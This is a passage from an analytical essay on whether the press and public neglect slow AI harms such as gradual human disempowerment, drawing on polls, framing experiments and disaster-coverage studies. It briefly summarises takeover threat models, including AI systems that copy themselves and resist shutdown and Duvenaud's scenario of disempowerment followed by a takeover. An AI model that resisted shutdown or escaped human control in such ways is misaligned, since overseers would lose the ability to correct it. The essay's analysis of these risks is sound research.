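Open-ended questions measure attention better than yes-or-no questions, because people have to name the harm themselves, while someone who says "yes" to a pollster may never have thought about the subject before. In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked people to rate AI's risks to society and explain the rating in their own words. According to *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*, 57% of adults rated the risks as high or very high. The most common reason in this group, at 27%, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections, such as by making people lazy or less able to think critically. Another 18% mentioned damage to accurate information, 17% mentioned people's ability to control AI, and 11% mentioned crime and other malicious uses.

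This is probably the best evidence for the first claim. The harm people named most often was slow, with no date or obvious culprit, and Pew had not suggested it in the question. One teacher described AI as slowly taking over children's curiosity and problem-solving, which closely fits the idea of a slow structural risk. But the people who named this harm were only about 15% of all adults (27% of 57%), and even they were answering a question about AI.

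Few people bring up AI when a survey question doesn't mention it. In the first seven months of 2026, the share of Americans who told Gallup (2026) that computers or technology were the country's most important problem reached 1% only in April and stayed below 0.5% in every other month. Even if everyone who named unemployment or jobs had AI in mind, the two categories together would total less than 4% in every month. Terrorism and the environment each stood at 1% in July, so the low figure doesn't show that slow problems are at a special disadvantage.

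Jain's poll shows the same pattern for extinction. Only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. Slow AI harms therefore get ample attention compared with other AI risks, but not compared with the cost of living.

AI campaigners have encountered the same preference for nearby harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilization, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. They report that concern rises when messages deal with lost jobs, unstable relationships or mental health. If that is right, someone who wants the public to care about AI has good reason to talk about slow harms.

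### The argument that extinction talk crowds out present harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) summarize a common complaint that speculation about future systems diverts attention from demonstrated harms and suits technology companies. They cite *AI Causes Real Harm*, a 2023 essay by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, have made similar arguments, as did the editors of *Nature*, who in 2023 called fearmongering about existential risk "not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). A committee of Britain's House of Lords also warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, although *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* notes that the committee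 would not rule out catastrophe.

Some versions of the complaint are specifically about slow harm. *AI Is an Existential Threat*, a 2023 Scientific American essay by an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, argues that people lose the capacity for judgment as they hand over decisions about whom to hire or who should get a loan. It argues that fantasies about a coming cataclysm "obscure these more subtle costs". The ethicist's view is surprisingly close to that of people who worry about gradual disempowerment, who also think that a slow loss of human capacities goes unnoticed while everyone watches for a catastrophe.

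Stories about AI doom could crowd out coverage of slower harms because they attract readers. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites a *Guardian* writer who said his piece on worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as its best-case companion. It also notes that an essay about "God-like AI" was the *Financial Times* website's most-read story on the day it appeared. An editor who noticed this might well commission more such stories. But these anecdotes compare doom stories with good news or with that day's other stories. They don't show that doom stories draw more readers than articles about layoffs or biased software would, as the argument requires.

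Attention to both kinds of risk may also have grown for the same reason. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the distraction argument step by step and questions whether talk of existential risk caused the hype and investment that critics blame on it. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT set off the investment, which then made people worry about existential risk. The paper accepts that talk of extinction could distract people if it were very abstract and explicitly played down present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and argues that people who worry about one AI risk tend to worry about others too. Neither argument shows what people do after reading about extinction.

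### The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 to find out. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a company that supplies paid survey participants, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. No one took part in more than one study.

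Each participant in a treatment group read five headlines with their opening text. One group read only about existential threats from AI, another about its immediate dangers, and a third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like those in the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this capability question might mix up two judgments, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. Study 3 used all three questions.

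The table shows the effects of reading the existential headlines. A positive number means higher ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted their p-values for the number of tests. Results with an adjusted p-value below 0.05 count as statistically significant.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
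| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
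| Immediate risks: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Crowding out would make the estimates for immediate risks negative, but six of the seven are positive. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate risks in Study 2, narrowly misses statistical significance, so a critic could fairly call it a warning sign. However, it did not recur in the larger Study 3. The unadjusted p-value there, 0.45, implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a fall as large as 0.42 unlikely.

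The ratings also support the first claim. Participants in Study 3 rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because existential harms would be catastrophic. The ten-point scale may have measured general unease as much as considered comparison.

These experiments are a good test of whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms, but the critics' complaint is mostly about competition for institutions' limited attention. An editor with one reporter on the AI beat has to choose between a story about extinction and a story about a welfare algorithm, and a legislature has limited time for hearings. Participants in the experiments faced no such choice and could rate everything as serious. They also read five headlines in one sitting, whereas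 crowding out in the world would happen over months. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

Hoes and Gilardi compared present risks with hypothetical ones, the two columns of the earlier four-cell table, rather than slow risks with sudden ones. Their immediate risks include both slow harms, such as job loss, and sudden ones, such as a fake pornographic video.

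### The surge of September 2026

News about extinction increased sharply on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data (TechSpot, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction*, 2026). In a post on X, he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Hubinger also put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above one in ten.

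Coxon's post had 104 million views by the next day, according to Hopkins' *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (2026), and the *Wall Street Journal* ran the story within hours. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) lists CBS, the BBC, the *Guardian* and Axios among the outlets that followed. Axios' explainer *Here's how AI could kill us all*, for example, describes engineered weapons, attacks on infrastructure, AI systems that copy themselves and resist shutdown, and systems that build better versions of themselves. It mentions centralized power and a loss of control over society in passing, but it does not describe people gradually losing influence.

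Polls from the following weeks show no sign that talk of extinction crowded out concern about everyday harms. At the end of September, 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. After three weeks of stories about autonomous AI agents, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% were more worried about the agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) still found concern about jobs ten days after the resignation. In October, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) of the Associated Press reported from the AP-NORC poll that the vast majority of Americans wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers as well as keeping AI under human control.

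It is less clear whether the surge changed many minds about extinction. SmarterArticles cites an October 2025 YouGov survey in which 53% of Americans already thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026 among liberals and stayed almost flat among conservatives, but those readings are three years apart, so the surge may not explain the rise. Gallup's figure for technology did not change between August and September, but Gallup usually interviews in the first half of the month, so many September respondents may have answered before the story broke.

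Like the experiments, these polls measure readers. To test crowding out in newsrooms, someone would have to count stories about layoffs, bias and surveillance in the same outlets before and after September 8. The count might have fallen because editors dropped those stories to make room, or risen because editors put more reporters on AI, as Boydstun's account of alarms and patrols would predict, and some of those reporters then turned to slower problems.

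The surge also counts against the claim that slowness hardly matters. The danger Coxon described was no greater on September 8 than the day before, and other researchers had given similar warnings for years. His resignation gave reporters a date, a named person and a conflict with a famous company, which is much of what Galtung and Ruge thought a story needed. Slow harms may get steady attention without getting surges this large. But an employee could also resign over a slow risk, such as the erosion of oversight, which would give reporters a date and a person too, although the danger might be harder to explain in a headline.

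### What attention to jobs leaves out

The loss of jobs, privacy and creativity are slow harms that people can picture in their own lives. Gradual disempowerment involves a further step, in which people whose work is no longer needed also lose influence over companies and the state. A voter could follow every report on layoffs and support generous payments for the unemployed without encountering that idea. Heavy coverage of job losses is therefore weak evidence that people are paying attention to the loss of political influence.

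A few polls come closer to measuring concern about gradual disempowerment. In May, 78% of Americans told CBS News (2026) that AI companies were trying to encourage AI's use to give themselves more power, the same share that said the companies wanted to replace workers. This is suspicion of particular companies, and gradual disempowerment could happen even if no company wanted it. The 17% who mentioned control of AI in Pew's open-ended question may be closer to that concern. One man wrote that society would be too slow to regulate a technology that outpaces people's ability to anticipate its effects, which is a worry about oversight. Others in that group may have been thinking of a robot uprising, as may many of the people who told AP-NORC they want AI under human control.

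Specialists do pay attention to the centralization of power. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, 23.5% put it among their top three concerns for 2025 to 2030, second only to weapons and cyberattacks out of 24 risks. This concern is related to gradual disempowerment but distinct from it. Centralization gives some people power over others, whereas in gradual disempowerment nearly everyone could lose influence, including the executives who approved each step. A pollster could ask about disempowerment directly, for example whether ordinary people will have more or less say over their government in 20 years if AI does most of the work.

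## The case that low attention to gradual disempowerment is deserved

Low attention to a risk is a problem only if the risk deserves more. One view is that attention to AI harms roughly follows the evidence for them. Newspapers report car crashes because they happen, and job losses because economists can look for them in employment figures. The claim that people will gradually lose influence as AI replaces their participation rests on an argument and some historical analogies, so an editor who gives it little space may be judging it correctly.

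Most of the material for this view comes from writers who were not discussing the news. Some argue that AI will spread slowly enough for societies to adapt, and others argue that the disempowerment scenarios leave out how societies behave. Another argument, which would apply to any slow risk, is that news exists to tell people what they don't expect.

### Time to adapt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because a new method changes little until somebody turns it into a product, people learn to use it, and organizations, laws and norms then change around it.

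Each of these stages can only happen so fast. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan draws an analogy to the electrification of factories, which had to reorganize before they benefited much from electricity. He also recalls that in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades.

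Delay matters because people make decisions at every stage. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) describes a long causal chain between what AI can do and what it does to society, with "many points of leverage." A hospital can decline a diagnostic system, a union can bargain over it, and a legislature can require a doctor's signature. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that people will spend more and more of their work controlling AI, which is nearly the opposite of losing oversight. Better models would not refute their argument, because most of the limits they describe lie outside the models.

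The economic figures so far fit this account. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a later essay by the same pair, cites the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that American economic growth had been average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. But the early years of gradual disempowerment could look much the same, since in its milder version people grow richer while they lose influence. The figures are therefore stronger evidence against sudden mass unemployment than against a slow loss of power.

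The 2026 essay also gives a reason to put other risks first. The speed limits apply to AI's effects on jobs but not to attackers, who can use a model without waiting for any organization to adopt it. A newspaper with limited space might therefore cover cyberattacks now and leave the slow risks until their effects are visible.

Kulveit and colleagues think that time alone is not enough, because they expect the means people would use to correct course, including votes, wages and consumer choice, to erode. Suppose labor's share of American GDP fell from 60% by two percentage points a year. It would halve in 15 years, and everyone would have time to notice. But workers who went on strike then would be withholding work that earned half its original share of national income, and they would have a smaller share of the economy's money to withhold in a boycott.

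People could also lose the ability to take work back from AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop paying for skills they expect AI to make worthless, before AI can replace them. If medical schools had followed Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, hospitals would now depend on AI to read scans because of a wrong forecast. The schools kept training them, which is a small point in Narayanan and Kapoor's favor.

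The disagreement is largely about whether people will keep their leverage throughout the transition. If they do, attention can come after the harm is visible, but if their leverage shrinks along the way, attention is most useful early, while voters and workers can still act on what they learn. In that case, the slowness of the change is a reason for more coverage. Nobody has measured whether people's leverage is shrinking or how quickly.

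Having time to respond to a risk also doesn't mean a society will use it. In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, but admit that policy responses to build it have been "underwhelming". They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that people who expect superintelligence also support, such as company transparency and legal protection for safety researchers. One reason they give is that resilience needs many agencies and legislators to work together, which the American government does badly. They were writing mostly about cyberattacks and biological weapons, which have obvious attackers and victims. A risk with neither seems unlikely to get a faster response.

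Narayanan and Kapoor do not dismiss slow harms. In his slides, Narayanan advises people to worry about "unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence", and to protect the parts of democracy that AI weakens, such as a free press and fair labor markets. A reader persuaded by them might want fewer articles about humanity losing control and more about the decline of local newspapers. In their guide, they also concede that the whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI systems come to improve themselves.

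The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labor market in 2035. But she asks whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. That change could happen slowly, so their timetable doesn't rule it out.

### Scenarios that leave society out

A forecast may also deserve little attention if it doesn't explain how people would behave while it came true. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, brings this charge against both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh, whose accumulative scenario has many smaller disruptions wearing society down until it collapses. Jedlička, who works at the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, credits both with bringing the economy, culture and politics into the study of AI risk. He thinks they then use the social sciences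 only superficially. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Both scenarios extend current trends and treat technology as the main cause of social change.
2. They include feedback that makes the risks worse, but none that holds them back.
3. They give almost no role to organized resistance or conflict.
4. They assume that AI spreads in much the same way everywhere.
5. In earlier periods of rapid technological change, people's reactions and the differences between their institutions often altered what happened.
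6. A smooth slide into disempowerment is therefore unlikely.

The charge of technological determinism against Kulveit and colleagues is weaker than it first appears. In their account, firms hand decisions to AI because rival firms are doing so, and rivalry is a social process. The same technology would put much less pressure on a firm without competitors. Jedlička has a stronger point when he quotes their phrase "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives", because they do write as if the outcome of the competition were nearly settled.

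Jedlička overstates the point about feedback. Kulveit and colleagues do consider the state and public opinion as a brake, but they expect companies' growing influence to overcome it. They don't estimate how strong the two forces are or specify the conditions under which the brake would work. It might work in a country with powerful unions and strict limits on lobbying, for example. Jedlička's broader complaint that the scenarios are underspecified is still valid.

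Jedlička's best point concerns resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to poison companies' training data, and American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička adds that the workers now under threat are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than earlier workers were. By his account, Kulveit and colleagues barely discuss such conflict and assume that security forces equipped with AI would prevent a revolution.

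But resistance can fail, and Jedlička himself says that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's coauthors, thinks protest could even hasten the loss of freedom. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he imagined a country where 30% or 40% of people have no job and plenty of time to block roads. The government would feel forced to restrict protest, and it would no longer need to let people move around freely so they could get to work. This is speculation too, but it describes one way that people could resist and still be disempowered.

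Conflict would make the process more visible. Strikes, riots and crackdowns have dates and participants, so reporters would cover them. If Jedlička is right, the shortage of attention to gradual disempowerment might partly correct itself, but possibly only after people had lost much of their bargaining power.

Jedlička is surely right that the spread of AI will differ between countries. The European Union regulates markets and protects workers more than the United States does, and China's government tightly controls deployment and public debate. Kulveit and colleagues nonetheless call the outcome "global and permanent". Whether the differences last depends on how much a cautious country loses to a less cautious one, and neither side has evidence on this.

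One of Jedlička's examples shows that such differences can disappear. American railways had more than twenty incompatible track gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory did much to make one of them the standard. Jedlička himself uses the case to illustrate lock-in, where an early choice becomes hard to reverse. Lock-in could also make a loss of human influence hard to reverse.

Jedlička proposes that people react to what they believe about AI as much as to what it does, just as a rumor of bankruptcy can cause a run on a sound bank. He calls a strong enough reaction a "social singularity", in which the expectation of very powerful AI changes how people develop or govern it before it arrives. A forecast of disempowerment could then help prevent it.

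The public could plausibly push back and prove the forecast wrong. But this is an awkward argument for giving the subject little coverage, because people would have to hear the warning before they could react to it.

Despite his criticisms, Jedlička accepts that some paths may end in a form of disempowerment, and he says his framework is not a complete predictive model. He can also imagine events following the gradual scenarios for a long time until a sudden revolt interrupts them. His critique is a good reason to doubt that people will lose influence steadily and worldwide, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could end up with little influence through a more uneven process.

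### What the probability estimates rest on

Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who once led a team at Anthropic, told Wiblin that he puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%. That figure covers every route to a bad outcome. A sound estimate that high for gradual disempowerment alone would make the lack of coverage hard to defend, but Duvenaud gave only the total when Wiblin asked him to divide it between sudden and gradual disempowerment. He thinks the most likely future is a mixture, in which people gradually lose some influence and then a failure of AI alignment or a faster takeover finishes the process.

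The figure also depends on what Duvenaud counts as doom. He means a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, whether or not people are still alive. He expects competition to replace humans with something better at competing, much as he thinks every animal species has had to change beyond recognition or die. When Wiblin asked what the figure would be if a future full of intelligent but alien beings counted as good, Duvenaud said 5% or 10%, mostly because one stable power might lock in the wrong values.

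That lower figure, which comes from Duvenaud, is the closest thing here to a sceptical estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome but say they have not tried to quantify probabilities. Jedlička calls the gradual forecasts "rather unlikely" without giving a number. The two sides clearly disagree, but nobody can say whether they differ by ten percentage points or seventy.

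Simple arithmetic shows why estimates could vary so widely. Suppose gradual disempowerment requires five things: AI has to match people at nearly all work, institutions have to hand that work over to it, people's influence has to fall as a result, attempts to correct this have to fail, and the loss has to become permanent. The table shows the chance of all five for three people, each of whom uses a single probability for every step, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

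| Probability of each step | Probability of all five |
|---|---|
| 95% | 77% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 60% | 8% |

All three people could honestly say they find every step likely. Choosing between their views would require evidence about the individual steps, but no society has ever run without human labor, so there is no record of how often such a society goes wrong.

Duvenaud relies on analogies. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet it mostly missed out on the new wealth. He offers this as a warning to people who expect to stay in charge because they will own the machines. The example is useful, but by his own account the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms, which is much closer to the milder version of disempowerment than to doom.

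Duvenaud calls himself an amateur in these subjects and says that claims such as "humans won't be able to advocate for their own interests" are vague and very hard to make measurable. His coauthor Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, is working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud is helping to train a language model only on text written before about 1930. The aim is to find a way of prompting the model that predicts the headlines of 1940 well, then use the same method on a current model to predict the headlines of 2035. If it worked, forecasts of slow social change would have a track record for the first time.

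The evidence is also thin partly because few specialists have looked for it. Duvenaud complains that most economists stop at models in which machines make human workers more productive, and don't consider machines that can do everything. If experts neglect the question because there is little evidence, and their neglect keeps the evidence thin, then the lack of evidence is a weaker reason to dismiss the risk than it seems. That doesn't make the risk any more likely.

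A person could think gradual disempowerment is fairly likely and still put other problems first, because nobody knows how to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that no one has a concrete, plausible plan. Duvenaud thinks work on it is relatively even more underfunded than work on sudden loss of control, but also much harder to make progress on. The lack of a plan seems a fair reason for legislators to hold off on detailed laws, but it is a poor reason for researchers or reporters to ignore the subject, because a plan is more likely to appear if more people know that none exists.

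### News as surprise

Even if the sceptics are wrong and the slow decline is real and well documented, there is still an argument for giving it little space, because news is supposed to tell people what they don't already know. This is the reasoning behind unexpectedness as a news value, and information theory makes it precise. The surprisal of an event with probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits. An event that is certain to happen has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit.

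The table compares a one-in-a-thousand accident with a monthly figure, such as the share of working-age people who have jobs. Forecasters were 95% sure that this month's figure would continue its slow decline.

| Report | Probability beforehand | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| The accident happens | 0.001 | 9.97 bits |
| The monthly figure breaks its trend | 0.05 | 4.32 bits |
| The monthly figure continues its trend | 0.95 | 0.07 bits |

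It would take about 135 unsurprising monthly figures, more than eleven years' worth, to provide as much information as the one accident. By this standard, an editor who leads with the accident and leaves out the monthly figure is not being unfair to slow risks, because readers could have predicted the figure themselves.

But readers could have written the report only if they knew about the trend. Surprisal depends on whose probabilities you use. The forecasters were 95% sure of the decline, but a reader who had never heard of it might have given it a 1% chance, and for that reader the same report carries 6.6 bits. Most people have probably never heard of gradual disempowerment, so reports about it could be news to them even if they bore specialists.

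Small surprises also add up. If forecasters are 95% sure each month that the decline will continue, and it does so every month for ten years, the total surprise over the decade is 8.9 bits, nearly as much as the accident. At the start, they would have put the chance of 120 straight months of decline at about one in 470. An editor at a daily paper who judges each monthly figure separately will reject all 120, while the editor of a yearbook or a long magazine article, who looks at the whole decade, will find it newsworthy. So the surprise standard favors sudden events partly because of how often a publication comes out, which is close to what Galtung and Ruge argued about frequency.

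More importantly, surprisal does not measure harm. If the accident injured two people and the monthly decline eliminated 10,000 jobs each time, or 1.2 million over ten years, the surprisal of each would be unchanged. Similarly, if forecasters are 99% sure on Monday that a river will flood a town on Thursday, news of the flood carries only about 0.01 bits, however much damage it does. Monday's warning was the report that mattered, because people could still leave. A better test of what deserves coverage is how much harm is at stake and whether knowing about it would help anyone reduce it, and a fully expected trend can easily pass that test.

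The argument from surprise is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the sceptical case. Someone who thinks gradual disempowerment is unlikely can't also say that signs of it would be too predictable to report. If a sceptic gives it a 2% chance, a reliable sign that it had begun would carry about 5.6 bits of information, more than a monthly figure that breaks its trend. Reporters don't have such a sign, and probably won't until something like Turan's index exists.

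## Do slow harms get less coverage in other fields?

The separate record that Rosengren wanted exists for disasters and causes of death, because relief agencies and health officials count victims regardless of news coverage. Researchers have used these counts to compare droughts with earthquakes, and heart disease with murder, and have usually found that the slower harm got less coverage than its toll would suggest. But the most striking figure for the gap is very uncertain, and the usual way of measuring disaster coverage may be biased against slow disasters.

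### Disasters on American television

*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) makes the most detailed comparison. It uses an international database of 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002, and checks whether each one appeared in the evening news of ABC, CBS, NBC and, from 1995, CNN. The database includes events that kill at least 10 people, affect at least 100, or lead to a state of emergency or a call for international help.

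A disaster counted as covered if a story's headline or summary named both the country and the type of disaster, and the story aired between two days before the disaster began and 40 days after. By this measure, the networks covered roughly one disaster in ten, but the share varied greatly by type.

| Disaster type | Number | Share covered | Deaths needed to match one volcano death | Share given US relief |
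|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 102 | 30% | 1 | 27% |
| Earthquake | 559 | 33% | 2 | 21% |
| Fire | 129 | 14% | 12 | 13% |
| Storm | 1,175 | 14% | 280 | 17% |
| Flood | 1,675 | 9% | 674 | 22% |
| Landslide | 310 | 7% | 882 | 6% |
| Epidemic | 737 | 2% | 1,696 | 12% |
| Drought | 326 | 4% | 2,395 | 30% |
| Cold wave | 114 | 6% | 3,150 | 1% |
| Food shortage | 38 | 3% | 38,920 | 13% |

Smaller death tolls don't explain the low figures for slow disasters. Among events with a death toll in the database, the average drought killed 18,657 people and the average earthquake killed 1,522.

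The column of death ratios comes from a regression that controls for country, year, month and the number of people affected. With these and the number of deaths equal, a volcanic disaster was 64 percentage points more likely than a food shortage to get on the news. In a nearly identical regression, a tenfold rise in deaths added about 14 points. A food shortage would therefore need about 4.6 tenfold increases in deaths (64 divided by 14), or roughly 39,000 times as many deaths, to be as likely to get on the news. Eisensee and Strömberg's introduction rounds this ratio to 40,000 but attributes it to droughts, for which the ratio in their results is 2,395.

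The ratio also rests on very little data. The sample has only 38 food shortages, and the networks covered 3% of them, or about one. If they had covered two or three more, the ratio could have been far smaller. Taking the published standard error at face value, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 700 to about 440,000 food-shortage deaths per earthquake death.

The estimates for epidemics and droughts are firmer because there were more of these events. The same calculation gives about 280 to 2,000 epidemic deaths per earthquake death, and about 100 to 10,000 drought deaths. Even the low ends of these ranges show a wide gap between slow disasters and earthquakes. The figure of 38,920 suggests that food shortages rank last, but one covered case is too few to show how far behind they are.

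### What coverage did for the victims

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people, but the American networks did not cover it. On the same day they covered a shooting near Atlanta in which a student wounded six classmates, a month after the Columbine massacre. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, they had covered an Indian storm that killed 250. The US ambassador declared the earlier storm a disaster, which released American relief to its victims, but he made no declaration for the 1999 storm.

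Two storms are weak evidence, and even a correlation between coverage and aid across thousands of disasters could be misleading. Severe disasters attract more of both, and officials who already plan to send aid may alert the press. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore needed something that changed a disaster's coverage without changing how much its victims needed help.

They used two measures of competing news. One was the Olympics, which took place 18 times in the period and were the subject of an average of 3.6 network stories a day. The other was news pressure, the number of minutes a typical broadcast gave to its top three items, averaged over the 40 days after a disaster. On the evening of O.J. Simpson's acquittal in October 1995, for example, the top three items took up an average of 16 and a half minutes. Neither measure was detectably related to how many people the disasters killed or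 affected.

When news pressure was 2.4 minutes higher, a disaster's chance of coverage fell by 4 percentage points and its chance of relief by 3. During the Olympics, the chance of coverage fell by about 5 points and the chance of relief by about 6. If competing stories affected relief only by displacing disaster coverage, the effect of coverage is the fall in relief divided by the fall in coverage. For news pressure, this ratio implies that about three in four disasters that lost coverage also lost relief. Combining both measures and adjusting for each disaster's toll, Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that coverage raised the chance of relief by 68 points (standard error 25), though an effect as small as 20 points would also fit the data.

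This estimate applies only to disasters that the networks would cover in a quiet month and skip in a busy one. For many other disasters, coverage would not have affected whether relief was sent. The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake was certain to bring relief regardless, and many minor disasters would have received none even if they had led the news. Across all disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg think coverage raised the chance of relief by at most about 16 percentage points. They treat this as an upper limit because journalists and officials probably both respond to suffering that the database does not record.

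They also express the effect in deaths. In one of their regressions, the chance of relief rises by 0.0442 for each unit of the natural logarithm of deaths, and falls by 0.0078 for each extra minute of news pressure. Over the 34 years, news pressure ranged from 4.42 to 14.19 minutes. A disaster at the peak has the same chance of relief as one at the low point if its extra deaths make up for the extra pressure:

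0.0442 × ln(ratio of deaths) = 0.0078 × (14.19 − 4.42)

The right-hand side is 0.0762. Dividing by 0.0442 gives 1.72, and e raised to that power is 5.6, so the disaster at the peak would need 5.6 times as many deaths. But that compares the two most extreme moments in the data. For a more ordinary difference of 2.4 minutes, the ratio is about 1.5.

A big story might also reduce relief by distracting officials, regardless of coverage. To test this, Eisensee and Strömberg dropped the third of disasters in each year with the highest news pressure, reasoning that an ambassador is unlikely to declare a disaster just because nothing else is happening. The estimate barely changed, although it became much less precise. They also dropped the four Summer Games that had caused political disputes, and relief fell just as much during the remaining Olympics.

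The result is less informative about slow disasters. It held when Eisensee and Strömberg included only types of disaster with clear starting dates, such as earthquakes and storms, but they did not estimate it separately for droughts, epidemics and food shortages. Droughts received American relief more often than earthquakes did, 30% of the time against 21%, with about an eighth of the coverage. This may be because droughts are larger, or because officials have months to notice them. The relief may also have been very small, since the study records only whether it was given, and for most of the period an ambassador could release no more than $25,000 without further approval. More coverage might have brought help to more drought victims, but governments evidently can respond to slow disasters that get little television coverage.

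### Foreign news since 2016

A newer study, *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters* (Fetzer and Garg, 2025), covers far more of the world's press, using 135 million articles from 466 news outlets in 123 countries. For each disaster since 2016, it measures how much more outlets in other countries wrote about the affected country in the three days after the disaster began than in the surrounding days.

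Fetzer and Garg found that foreign coverage of a country rose by 7.4% after an earthquake, 2.9% after a technological accident such as a transport crash, 2.1% after a wildfire and 1.3% after a storm. They counted every article about the country, whatever its subject, so 7.4% is a substantial rise. They found no robust rise after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures. The ranking was similar across reporting countries, so a few large Western outlets do not explain it.

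The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026 with the same main result, according to University of Warwick's *Research finds that global media distorts coverage of climate disasters* (2026). Warwick and the preprint both give the number of disasters as 3,769, but University of Bonn's *Droughts and Floods Attract Little Media Attention* (2026) gives it as just over 2,600.

Two features of the method weaken a finding of "no rise" in coverage. Fetzer and Garg estimated the rise separately for each disaster and each reporting country, and set an estimate to zero if it was statistically weak. A drought that led many newspapers to run one extra article each could therefore count as no increase. Their averages for each disaster type also don't adjust for deaths. Coverage climbed steeply once a disaster had killed more than about 20 people, so earthquakes may lead the ranking partly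 because they kill many people at once.

The study also leaves out newspapers' reporting on disasters in their own countries. The University of Bonn notes that droughts generally get coverage only where they hit. The study's result is therefore relevant to foreign aid, but it is a poor guide to how a national press treats a slow problem at home.

### Disasters without a starting date

Both studies search for news in a window around the date a disaster began. An earthquake has a precise starting time, but someone compiling a database has to choose a starting date for a drought. The most newsworthy part of a drought, when crops fail or people leave their villages, may come many months after that date.

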